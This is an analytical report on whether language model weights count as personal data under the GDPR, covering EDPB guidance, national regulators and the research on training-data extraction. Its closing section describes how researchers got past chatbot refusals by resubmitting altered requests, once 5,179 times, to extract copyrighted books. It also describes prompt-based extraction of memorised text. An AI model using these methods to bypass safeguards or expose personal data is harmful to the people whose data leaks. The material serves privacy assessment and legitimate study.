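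A better defense of the missing threshold is that it would mean nothing unless the EDPB also fixed the attack, the number of attempts and the attacker's prior knowledge. In the example of Mia's phone number, the likelihood of extracting it from the same weights is 0.01 percent for one attempt and over 99 percent for 50,000. This explains why the EDPB set no single number for all models, but not why it gave no worked example for even one common type of model.

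The complaint that large models can never pass is more serious. If a training set covers 100 million people, and each has only a one in a million chance of exposure, about 100 will still be exposed. The risk also varies from person to person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 language models for facts about 200 people by checking how each model ranked the true answer against false alternatives across differently worded prompts. Memorization increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. This suggests a lower risk for Mia, who appears on few pages, but the developer's model still fails if it reveals data about anyone.

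One reply is that the legal test covers only reasonable means, so a theoretical possibility of extraction does not rule out anonymity. Jameson and colleagues also question how an attack on a model could count as a "legal means" of identification under *Breyer*. That argument may help a developer whose model leaks personal data only to criminals, but not one whose chatbot gives it to people who simply ask. For large general-purpose models trained on the open web, the critics are probably right that developers cannot currently meet the standard.

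The difficulty large chatbots would have in passing the standard does not show that it is wrong. A test they could easily pass would have to ignore personal data that their users can already obtain. A statistical model with a handful of coefficients, computed from thousands of patients, could plausibly pass. Failing is also not a ban, since the EDPB accepts that developers may be able to justify processing personal data in a model on the basis of their legitimate interests.

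Case-by-case review leaves developers uncertain. Jameson and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the Opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expect national authorities to diverge. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) took the opposite view, welcoming a harmonized position that would bring "much needed clarity". Both have a point, because authorities now share a question and a list of evidence, but two of them could read the same test report and disagree about whether the remaining risk is insignificant. *PETLP* (2025), a guide for researchers who use social media data, turns the question and the list into usable advice. It tells researchers never to assume that a model is anonymous, to test it against known attacks, to keep the results, and not to expect a pass to last. *Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026) still described the status of information held in parameters as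 a question that data protection law does not directly answer. By then the EDPB had published more detailed draft guidelines on anonymization, which also cover AI models.

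## How would the EDPB's 2026 draft test apply to a model?

Less than a year after the EDPB's Opinion, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information that matched codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

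The Court agreed with the SRB that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. But according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (adopted 7 July 2026), the Court also reasoned that a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when it collects the data. The comments were personal data for the SRB at that point, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

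The same could happen with a model. Suppose a hospital trains a small language model on patient records that use codes instead of names, and gives the weights to a university for its own research. A researcher there prompts the model and gets "patient 4471 has epilepsy". The hospital can look up 4471. If the university can't, and nothing else in the output points to a particular patient, the weights may be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the university.

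A general-purpose chatbot is different because its training text is full of real names. Anyone who can run the weights can type in a name and doesn't need a separate list. The relative view of personal data therefore matters much less for a chatbot's weights than for a coded list.

### Whose abilities count?

The draft has a *contextual approach* and a *simplified approach*. Under the contextual approach, which is the legal standard, an assessor looks separately at what each relevant party can access, what it already knows and what else it could find out. Under the simplified approach, the assessor asks only whether anyone with the necessary access and resources could identify a person. This is easier and more cautious, but it may lead a developer to treat a model as personal data when the law doesn't require it. The EDPB notes that outsiders cannot use the simplified approach to prove a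 violation. If Mia complained about the hospital's model, she would need to show more than that somebody could identify her in theory.

The relevant parties depend on who is supposed to receive the anonymous data. For published weights, that is potentially everyone. For weights on a private server, it includes the developer and anyone else who might realistically get hold of the file, such as a rogue employee or a hacker. A cloud company that stores the weights on the developer's instructions must use the developer's perspective, even if it cannot identify anyone itself. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the file to someone who may be able to identify people, the file is personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the holder too. A developer therefore could not publish weights as anonymous just because its own staff could not identify anyone.

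The EDPB's 2024 Opinion left open how much a holder's motives count. The EDPB now warns against relying on "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people can identify someone by accident. An assessor may still compare the value of the information with the cost and risk of getting it. VISCHER suggests that a company may treat a model as free of personal data if it only wants to summarize its own documents. The EDPB's warning weakens that suggestion, because the company's employees could type a colleague's name at any time.

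HmbBfDI's argument that extraction may be illegal still applies under the draft, but in a weaker form. Assessors can generally assume that people obey the law, but evidence of poor enforcement, earlier breaches or large gains from breaking it can rebut that assumption. A developer can forbid extraction in its license, but a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

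### Three criteria, and the one that suits models

The draft has three criteria, updated from guidance of 2014. Data passes *No Record Isolation* if no combination of attributes in it is unique to one person. A table with only one female vet born in 1988 would fail. Data passes *No Linkage* if nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the example of a customer database that omits names but lists birth year, gender and approximate location. A business partner may have a marketing database with the same details and names, which it could match with the customer records. Data passes *No Inference* if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. If data passes all three, its holder can safely consider it anonymous.

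The criteria on isolation and linkage are designed mainly for data with separate records, and weights are not organized into records. The EDPB discusses AI models alongside aggregate data and describes them as representing correlations between pieces of the original information. The result for a model therefore depends mainly on the No Inference criterion.

Treating a model as an aggregate resembles Datatilsynet's comparison with a statistical report, but it leads to a different result. Under paragraph 17 of the draft, information can relate to a person even if the link is not apparent and someone has to process the data to reveal it. In one example, a report puts a company's total annual pay for its six engineers at €550,000, and another puts the cost of a team of five of them at €480,000. Neither report gives the sixth engineer's salary, but anyone with both can work out that it is €70,000.

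For a model, the processing is running a prompt. Paragraph 82 describes giving a model additional information, such as a name, to elicit new information about a particular person. If the resulting inference is also meaningful, the model fails No Inference. The word "new" excludes cases in which a user pastes in an email about Mia and the model repeats it.

### Mia's records, with and without

An inference is *specific* if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be *meaningful* as well, it must rely on the data under test, be impossible to get from general knowledge or from data about the population at large, and be something whose use could affect the person's rights and interests.

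These conditions separate leaks from ordinary learning. In the EDPB's example, a bank's old loan records do not become personal data just because the bank uses patterns in them to judge a new applicant. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, calls this distinction vital for AI because almost every useful model supports predictions about people it was not trained on.

Suppose Mia Müller is a vet in Husum, a small town in northern Germany, and she once mentioned her epilepsy on a public forum under her own name. A user asks a language model whether the vet Mia Müller from Husum speaks German, whether she has a dog and whether she has any illnesses. The model answers yes, yes and epilepsy. All three answers are specific. Paragraph 71 sets out three ways to find out whether they rely on her data.

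The preferred way is to *trace the inference*. This takes one subtraction for the engineer's salary. For Mia, someone would have to follow the model's calculations from her name to "epilepsy" and show where the connection came from. Researchers can only partly do this, and the EDPB recognizes that automated processing may be too opaque to trace.

The next option is to *compare results with and without her records*. In the notation of footnote 43, D is the original data, here the training text. A is the process applied to it, here training, so A(D) is the finished model. The developer removes everything about Mia from D, which gives D′, and trains again in the same way to get A(D′). It then asks both models the same questions. If an answer works equally well with A(D′), it cannot depend on Mia's data, because D′ contains none. With made-up figures, the results might look like this:

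| Answer about Mia | Probability from A(D), trained with her data | Probability from A(D′), trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| She speaks German | 99% | 99% |
| She has a dog | 62% | 60% |
| She has epilepsy | 45% | 1% |

The first answer follows from her name and town. The second comes almost entirely from what the model learned about vets in general. The third relies on her forum post and is also meaningful, since it might lead an employer or insurer to treat her differently. Researchers call the gap between the two models counterfactual memorization.

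Paragraph 71 covers only the clear case, in which someone can draw the inference from one version but not the other, so it doesn't resolve the dog example. In another footnote, the EDPB suggests that the data should change an observer's belief significantly, enough that the change could affect how someone acts. Nobody is likely to treat Mia differently because the chance that she has a dog is 62 percent rather than 60, so this answer would not count. But the EDPB gives no figure for cases in between, such as a rise from 1 to 5 percent in the chance that she has epilepsy.

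The comparison is also hard to carry out. Done literally, it means training a second model for each person who complains, which no developer of a large model could afford. Removing all of Mia's data is difficult too. Another user may have quoted her post, or written that "the vet in Husum" had a seizure. If the developer misses such a page, A(D′) may also answer "epilepsy", and the original model will wrongly pass.

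The test can also clear a model that produces a damaging false statement about Mia. Suppose the model confuses her with another Mia Müller and outputs that she was convicted of fraud. Removing the vet's records would not change that output. The statement would still be personal data about her when it appeared on a user's screen. But it would not be evidence that the weights contained her data, though they might well contain the other woman's.

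If neither method is possible, for example because the original dataset no longer exists, the holder can *show that general knowledge would have been enough*. This creates a rebuttable presumption that the inference did not rely on the person's data. A company that downloads a model will often have to use this method, since it doesn't have the training text. It could explain the answers about German and the dog this way, but not the answer about epilepsy, because nothing about vets or Husum suggests epilepsy.

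This method has a problem with famous people. Donald Trump's date of birth is general knowledge in the everyday sense, so a developer could argue that a model reveals nothing meaningful by giving it. The with-and-without comparison would give the opposite result, because a model trained on no text about Trump would not know the date. The better reading is that "general knowledge" excludes facts learned from records about the person in question. Otherwise, the facts a model has memorized most thoroughly would be the easiest to disregard.

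The condition about rights and interests is another weak point. If the model has memorized only that Mia's favorite color is green, a developer could say that this fact affects none of her rights, so the inference is not meaningful. Yet the EDPB accepts elsewhere in the draft that information can relate to someone through its content alone. This gap may be small in practice, since even a trivial preference can be useful for advertising.

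### How good does an attack have to be?

Under paragraph 87, an attack can be imperfect, but its results must be accurate enough, and the attacker confident enough in them, to distinguish a person and treat them differently. Success against one person can be enough, as in the 2024 Opinion, and paragraph 36 applies the same rule to datasets.

The law firm Sidley, in its summary *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), reads the draft as allowing a record-by-record assessment, so that a few personal records do not make a whole dataset personal. This applies only if a company handles the personal and non-personal records separately. Otherwise, the EDPB wants the company to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. A company can move Mia's row out of a table and store it elsewhere, but it cannot do that with a set of weights. A model that exposes only Mia's data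 would therefore bring the whole set of weights under the GDPR.

However, the attacker must be able to tell which result is right. The EDPB gives the example of someone who tries to infer the salaries of everyone at a large organization and succeeds for one employee, but can only guess which one. This does not violate No Inference. Similarly, if a model gives phone numbers for 1,000 people and only one is real, a user who cannot tell which one it is has learned very little. The developer loses this defense if the real number stands out or the user can check it.

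The draft also gives less weight to cost than HmbBfDI did. Paragraph 92 states that most documented techniques need limited resources and can run on ordinary hardware. Attacks on aggregate data may need more computing power, but attackers can rent it. Getting the additional information for an attack may be harder, but the EDPB expects AI agents to make both this and the attack itself cheaper. It gives no figures, and its claim is strongest for data with separate records. Still, an agent could write hundreds of versions of a prompt, run them and compare the answers with public web pages. Much of this work was part of HmbBfDI's reason for finding that extraction took too much effort.

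Data can therefore stop being anonymous, and the holder is responsible for what it does with the data from then on. The EDPB recommends reassessing periodically and keeping a safety margin.

The draft also gives more weight to membership inference than HmbBfDI did. In the EDPB's example, someone works out that Alex's details were in a dataset about members of a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. The same reasoning would apply to a model trained only on data from patients with one disease.

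### When a model fails a criterion

If data fail a criterion, the assessor has to investigate further, but the data are not necessarily personal. For example, a table may contain a unique combination of answers to an opinion survey without giving anyone a realistic way to single out the person who gave them.

This defense is harder to make for a model that fails No Inference, because a specific inference already concerns an identified or identifiable person. The remaining question seems to be who could produce the inference, which depends on context. Suppose the hospital's model reveals an epilepsy diagnosis only if the prompt includes the exact time of a patient's admission. The model fails under the simplified approach, but under the contextual approach it might still be anonymous for a university that has no realistic way of learning admission times. The developer of a web-trained chatbot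 could rarely argue this, because a prompt containing a name and a town is often enough to produce the inference.

### Consultation on the draft

The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB accepted comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and committed to publishing them on its website. It has to consider them before adopting a final version. Based on earlier guidelines, Sidley expects the final version to keep much of the text, but notes that the EDPB has previously changed particular positions in response to comments.

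Outside the formal consultation, *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the contextual approach but calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". It objects that the list of possible attackers, which runs from neighbors to foreign intelligence agencies, may push assessors toward the worst case. It also recommends giving more credit for safeguards such as audits and controlled access, and setting clearer rules on when to reassess. It proposes a presumption of anonymity for organizations that use recognized methods and independent audits, with specific tests of AI models for memorization and leakage.

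The complaint about engineering is the most serious for model developers. The EDPB describes a sensible comparison between two models but doesn't explain how to approximate it at a reasonable cost, or how large a difference counts. The complaint about attackers is weaker, because the EDPB states that assessors need not consider every type of attacker in every case.

### Will the definition itself change?

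While the EDPB was working on the guidelines, the European Commission tried to change the definition of personal data in the GDPR, the law they interpret. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added a relative test. Under this test, according to a recital reproduced in a working document of the Council of the EU (2026), information is not personal data for an entity that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person.

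The amendment looks similar to *EDPS v SRB*, but the EDPB and the EDPS opposed it in a joint opinion. White quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The amendment and the case law may differ when a holder cannot identify anyone itself but passes data to someone who can. The EDPB reads the case law as making the data indirectly personal for that holder, whereas under the recital's wording, read alone, only the holder's own means count.

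The member states removed the new definition from their drafts early in 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The privacy policy think tank CIPL still recommended in *Simplification that Delivers* (June 2026) that lawmakers put the relative approach into Article 4(1). It argued that an overly broad definition diverts effort from the risks that matter to people. The position the member states agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymization.

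The European Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate with the member states. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading its work on the package, also opposes changing the definition, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The change therefore looks unlikely, but Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, warned in an October paper that attempts to revive it continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

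The amendment would probably have changed less for chatbot weights than the dispute suggests, because anyone who holds the weights can prompt them with a name. It would have mattered more for models trained on coded records, like the hospital's.

Another part of the package, Article 88bis of the member states' text, could affect chatbot developers more. It covers the processing of personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems chairs, argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make such processing lawful almost automatically, by presuming that companies have an overriding legitimate interest. White describes the changes more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground for processing and the need for safeguards. On either description, the article would make it easier to justify holding a model that fails the test for anonymity, without changing the test itself.

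## What do other authorities and lawmakers say?

The EDPB leaves the assessment of a particular model to national authorities. Most public bodies that have addressed the question, except those in Hamburg and Denmark, agree with the EDPB that a model can hold personal data but that not every model does. They differ mainly in what they have done next. France has written a procedure for determining whether a model holds personal data, Germany's federal commissioner has gathered opinions, and California has changed its statute.

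### France: the law may cover a model but not its use

France's data protection authority, CNIL, issued the most detailed instructions in July 2025. CNIL (2025) said in its announcement that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because such models memorize. Under the instructions, published in English as *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyze whether the GDPR covers the model. A provider who concludes that it doesn't must be able to show the authority why.

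The analysis starts with warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters relative to the data, and published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to require testing. In one example, a developer trains a neural network on household electricity data to recognize appliances. If only a few of the households own a certain appliance, the network may recognize it more confidently in their data than in other owners' data, which can reveal whose data the developer used. Neither the absence of warning signs nor a few quick prompts that fail to produce training text can rule out memorization.

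CNIL suggests tests that largely match the EDPB's list of attacks, but adds a measure of how much a given type of model can memorize. This measure could show that a small model cannot store most of its training data, but it would settle little about a large model.

CNIL recommends trying easy extraction attacks first. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on public web text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with the names replaced. Simple prompts extract personal data from the web text, so the GDPR applies. The hospital may stop testing there, but it must then assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. To show that they are better protected, it has to continue with harder attacks. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the organization that can do the testing.

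CNIL also says that when a model fails the test, the GDPR applies to the provider that holds it, but the use of a system built on that model may still fall outside the GDPR. This requires that even a malicious user have no realistic way to access the model itself, and that the provider attack its own system and find the likelihood of extraction insignificant. Customers would then not be processing the personal data in the model, although the GDPR would still cover any personal data in their prompts and documents.

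Under this approach, whether Danish agencies process the personal data in Copilot's models would depend on how well Microsoft's safeguards work, whereas Kammeradvokaten concluded that using the product is enough. Rosenthal's test depends partly on the customer's intentions, while CNIL looks at what the customer is unable to do. CNIL's criterion is easier to test, but usually only the provider can test it properly, so CNIL recommends that providers give customers enough documentation to check the provider's claim.

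A new attack could overturn the result of a provider's analysis for every customer at once. CNIL tells providers to repeat the analysis regularly and to treat a successful extraction as a possible data breach. In serious cases it may require them to retrain or withdraw the model. A provider that tested carefully is not necessarily at fault if an unforeseeable advance later makes extraction possible.

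Like the EDPB, CNIL sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. It may make testing more uniform through PANAME, a project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data.

### Germany: thirty opinions and no ruling

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, supervises federal bodies and telecommunications companies. In its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), the BfDI asked for views on memorized data and said that the consultation would not decide anything in advance. It deliberately defined memorization more broadly than researchers do, counting reproductions of the meaning as well as the exact words. By this definition, a model that responds to Mia's name with "she told an untruth" may have memorized the sentence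 about her. The broader definition makes sense for privacy, since a paraphrase can do the same harm, but it also makes memorization harder to prove, because a loose match is more likely to be a coincidence.

BfDI also asked whether running a model counts as processing personal data if its parameters represent such data, even when the output is not about anyone. Every prompt sets off a calculation that uses the parameters, so if the answer is yes, asking a chatbot for a pancake recipe involves processing Mia's data. The answer would change little for a company that already stores the weights, but it matters to a customer who only sends prompts to someone else's model.

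Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) evaluated 30 submissions for BfDI in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. More than half of the submissions came from business. One sixth of respondents thought that a language model is never anonymous, one sixth thought that it always is, and two thirds thought that it depends on the risk. One public body treats language models as non-anonymous because the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic, while another considers a model an abstract mathematical object that is always anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten noted that the second view contradicts the EDPB's Opinion.

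Respondents also disagreed about extraction. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, 37 percent called the risk real or high, while 27 percent called it low because, they said, only public figures were affected. Another 9 percent argued that the output is newly generated and therefore not personal data. These figures reflect the opinions of interested parties and are not evidence of what models hold. Bortnikov and Gosten told their audience that people can extract personal data from language models, and that the link to a person exists inside the model in abstract form.

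BfDI has not turned this into a general rule. Its annual report to parliament, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), calls the findings a basis for its further thinking. Meanwhile, its guide for federal bodies treats memorization as a risk and suggests filters and better preparation of training data, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*. The law firm Loschelder (2026) adds that BfDI recommends smaller language models where possible, to reduce unintended memorization.

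### The United Kingdom: some models contain personal data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) lists the argument that models do not "store" personal data among developers' misconceptions. The response refers to the ICO's 2020 guidance, which cited model inversion and membership inference as showing that AI models can inadvertently contain personal data. HmbBfDI does not draw this conclusion from membership inference.

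The ICO was more cautious about generative models. It said they "may embed" their training data in a retrievable form, which matters especially for models anyone can download, but it wanted more research on when this happens. A month later, in *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, the ICO repeated that some models contain personal data in a form that allows people to be identified, and welcomed the EDPB's Opinion.

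The ICO also rejects the defense that a developer processes personal data only incidentally, so a developer could not escape the law by calling the facts about people in its model a by-product. It warns against assuming that court rulings on search engines apply to generative AI, because generative AI creates something new from its sources and makes it harder for people to have information removed. The warning was for developers who hoped to benefit from those rulings, but it also weakens the comparison with search engines that Moerel and Storm use against developers.

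The ICO could be more precise in its code of practice on personal data in AI and automated decisions. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare the code, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). Later that month, the ICO (2026) included the code in its plans for the following year.

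### California: an AI system as a format

California's legislature addressed part of the question in Assembly Bill 1008, which the governor signed in September 2024. The bill amended the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information, effective January 2025, to say that such information can exist on paper, in ordinary digital files and in "abstract digital formats". These formats include compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law therefore groups AI systems with encrypted files, whereas HmbBfDI cites the difference between them as a reason to find no personal data in a model.

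The amendment establishes that an AI system can hold personal information, but not that any particular system does. Because it refers to systems rather than models, it could, read literally, cover a chatbot that can look Mia up on the web even if its weights contain nothing about her. The phrase "capable of outputting" also has no stated limit on effort. A program that picks random digits could eventually produce her phone number, though a court would presumably require more than chance.

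A bigger limitation is that the Act excludes publicly available information from personal information. This includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. If Mia lived in Fresno and mentioned her epilepsy on an open forum under her own name, a developer could argue that neither the post nor a copy of it in the weights is personal information under the Act. The GDPR has no such general exception. California law is clearer on format than any European legislation, but it may not cover much of the web text at issue in the European dispute.

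### The Council of Europe's draft

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organization separate from the EU, has been preparing guidelines on language models under Convention 108, its 1981 data protection treaty. The treaty's committee published a draft on 12 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), and the text was still a draft at the committee's June meeting (Council of Europe, 2026). *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a revised version of 26 August, which the committee was due to adopt in November. There is no confirmation that it did. Even if adopted, the guidelines would only interpret the treaty and create no new duties.

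The draft separates the model from the system and treats the model alone as too narrow a basis for judging privacy risk. The same weights can be part of a lawful or an unlawful system, depending in part on the tools and access permissions around them. According to Rijo, the draft warns that a system may process personal data even if none appears in its input or output. This comes close to answering BfDI's question about the pancake recipe. But the warning also covers connected components, such as a search tool or a memory of past conversations, so it doesn't imply that the weights hold personal data.

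### Has any enforcement case turned on the weights?

The best-known cases are in Italy and Ireland, and no decision in those cases appears to have depended on whether a model's weights contained personal data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Before it let the service return, it required OpenAI to let people correct false information in ChatGPT's outputs about them, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. In November 2024, six weeks before the EDPB's Opinion, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, telling people too little, failing to report a data breach to the Garante and having no age checks. OpenAI said it would appeal. None of these grounds required a finding about the weights, because collecting personal data and training on it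 count as processing whatever the model retains.

Because OpenAI had by then established itself in Dublin, the Garante also sent its file to Ireland's DPC so that the DPC could pursue any continuing violations. The contents of the weights could matter more at that stage, because if the model still holds the data, the company is still storing it even though training has ended.

Ireland's own cases also began with training. In September 2024, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks to people before developing its PaLM 2 model. In April 2025, it opened another into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. If the DPC finds that X's training was unlawful, it might have to consider what Grok's weights contain, because under the EDPB's Opinion, whether unlawful training affects later use of a model depends partly on whether the model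 is anonymous.

The Data Protection Commission's recent publications concentrate on the same stage. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its voluntary engagement with companies from 2021 to 2025, which is separate from its formal inquiries. The headings for its observations on AI include legal basis, transparency and data minimization, but not the anonymity of models.

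On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It gives no view on whether a model would retain the messages, but the question does not arise if they are kept out of training. An agent with access to the inbox can still read and repeat an email, but it gets the text from the inbox rather than from the model's weights.

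| Body | Date | Position on the model itself | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL (France) | July 2025 | The GDPR often applies; providers must analyze and usually test | Guidance |
| BfDI (Germany) | July 2025 to May 2026 | Treats memorization as a risk; no general rule on anonymity | Consultation and advice |
| ICO (UK) | December 2024 | Models can contain personal data; more research needed | Regulator's analysis; statutory code planned |
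| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | September and December 2026 | No stated view; focus on training | Report and public statement |
| Garante (Italy) | November 2024 | No finding; fine rested on other grounds | Decision against OpenAI, open to appeal |
| California legislature | September 2024 | Personal information can exist in AI systems able to output it | Statute |
| Council of Europe committee | August 2026 | Assess the whole system, not the model alone | Draft; adoption unconfirmed |

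## How much training data can be extracted by prompting?

The EDPB and France's CNIL expect developers to attack their own models before calling them anonymous, and extracting training text is one of the attacks they recommend. A successful extraction is hard to dispute because anyone can compare the output with the original. Researchers have extracted nearly complete copies of a few famous books, along with several thousand real email addresses and phone numbers. They have had much less success with details that appeared only once in the training data, which may be all it contains about a private person like Mia Müller.

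### What counts as extraction

Under the simplest standard, *verbatim extraction*, a model must output a passage that exactly matches its training text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, because a shorter one could occur by chance.

Researchers can pick a passage from the training data, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the rest. This is quicker than waiting for a memorized passage to turn up in the model's output. The method is called *extraction given a true prefix*, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common measure of memorization. The prompt and the missing part are typically 50 tokens each. The software always picks the most likely next token, so one attempt per passage is enough to give a yes or a no.

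A test that always picks the model's most likely next token can miss text that the model is able to reproduce. In an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the first 36 tokens of the continuation were correct. The next correct token was the second most likely, so the software picked a different one and the rest of the passage did not match the original. The test counts this as a failure. Yet with ordinary random sampling, the model produces the exact passage 16.2 percent of the time, so a user would need about six tries on average to get it.

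*Probabilistic extraction* therefore measures how often a passage would appear. If its probability is *p* in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if a model produces a passage in 2 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Raising that to 99 percent takes 228 attempts.

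A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *p* from one pass through the passage, as with *Mia Müller hat gelogen*, instead of running these attempts. Hayes and colleagues warn that the extraction rates developers publish with new models usually come from the yes-or-no test and may differ substantially from what users see. A phone number extracted on the fiftieth try is as useful as one extracted on the first, provided the user can check it.

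Researchers also have to decide how close a match must be to count as extraction. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) applied several measures to OLMo 2 32B, using the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages each time. The yes-or-no test with exact matching found 0.61 percent of the passages. Counting every passage the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of reproducing exactly raised this to 1.42 percent, and also allowing up to five token changes raised it to 2.57 percent. For some passages of *The Great Gatsby*, another model never produced the exact text but produced near copies more than 80 percent of the time. A typical difference was a space after a dash.

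So a developer's extraction rate can more than quadruple without any change to the model. The right measure depends on the information being extracted. A statement that Mia lied still means the same thing if a comma is missing, but one wrong digit makes her phone number useless, and five token changes could replace the whole number.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could output parts of its training text word for word, including personal details. In 2022, they reported that larger models output more of their training text, and that passages repeated more often in the training data are easier to extract. Each tenfold increase in model size or repetition added roughly the same amount to the share of text extracted (a log-linear relationship). Extraction also increased when the prompt included more of the text that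 preceded the passage in the training data. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) recounts both the 2021 and 2022 results.

Chatbots were harder to test because they tend to reply to a passage rather than continue it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this in an earlier version of ChatGPT with a simple, repetitive prompt. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that OpenAI had probably used for training. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contained none of the recovered text and was unrelated to it, so the result was good evidence that the model had retained that text.

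### Whole books from downloadable models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they prompted the model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the exact next 50. *The Great Gatsby* alone required about 27,000 of these calculations. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the 50 correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent each.

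Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for training. Yet it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing covered 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, and those with at least a 1 percent chance covered 91 percent. Passages with at least a 1 percent chance covered only 0.38 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel also in Books3.

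In these tests the researchers kept giving the model real text from the book. They also tried to recover *Harry Potter* from only its first few words, by feeding the model's own output back to it as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers' program inserted the next chapter heading.

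Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, but it refutes the general claim that a model's weights hold only abstract patterns of language.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial systems add safeguards, and their users usually can't see the model's probabilities or choose beam search. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four such systems. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked the system to continue, and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted altered versions of the request until one worked. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 versions with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

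They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. By that measure, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter* from Claude, 76.8 percent from Gemini, 70.3 percent from Grok and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Even the 4.0 percent amounted to about 3,200 words. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. None of the four models produced any such passages from a novel published after the companies had trained them.

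These figures are not a ranking of the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each, and they may not apply to newer models. But they weaken the argument that extraction takes too much effort. Continuing *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini. HmbBfDI objected to an earlier cost estimate because it left out the researchers' time and skill. The same objection applies here, because the team had to experiment with settings, although much of the remaining work was asking the system to continue.

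### Email addresses, phone numbers and private people

How much of a famous book a model holds is a poor guide to what it holds about a private person. Fans and reviewers quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, while that person's phone number may appear on a single page. A book also gives the model thousands of words of context, but a phone number may follow only a name.

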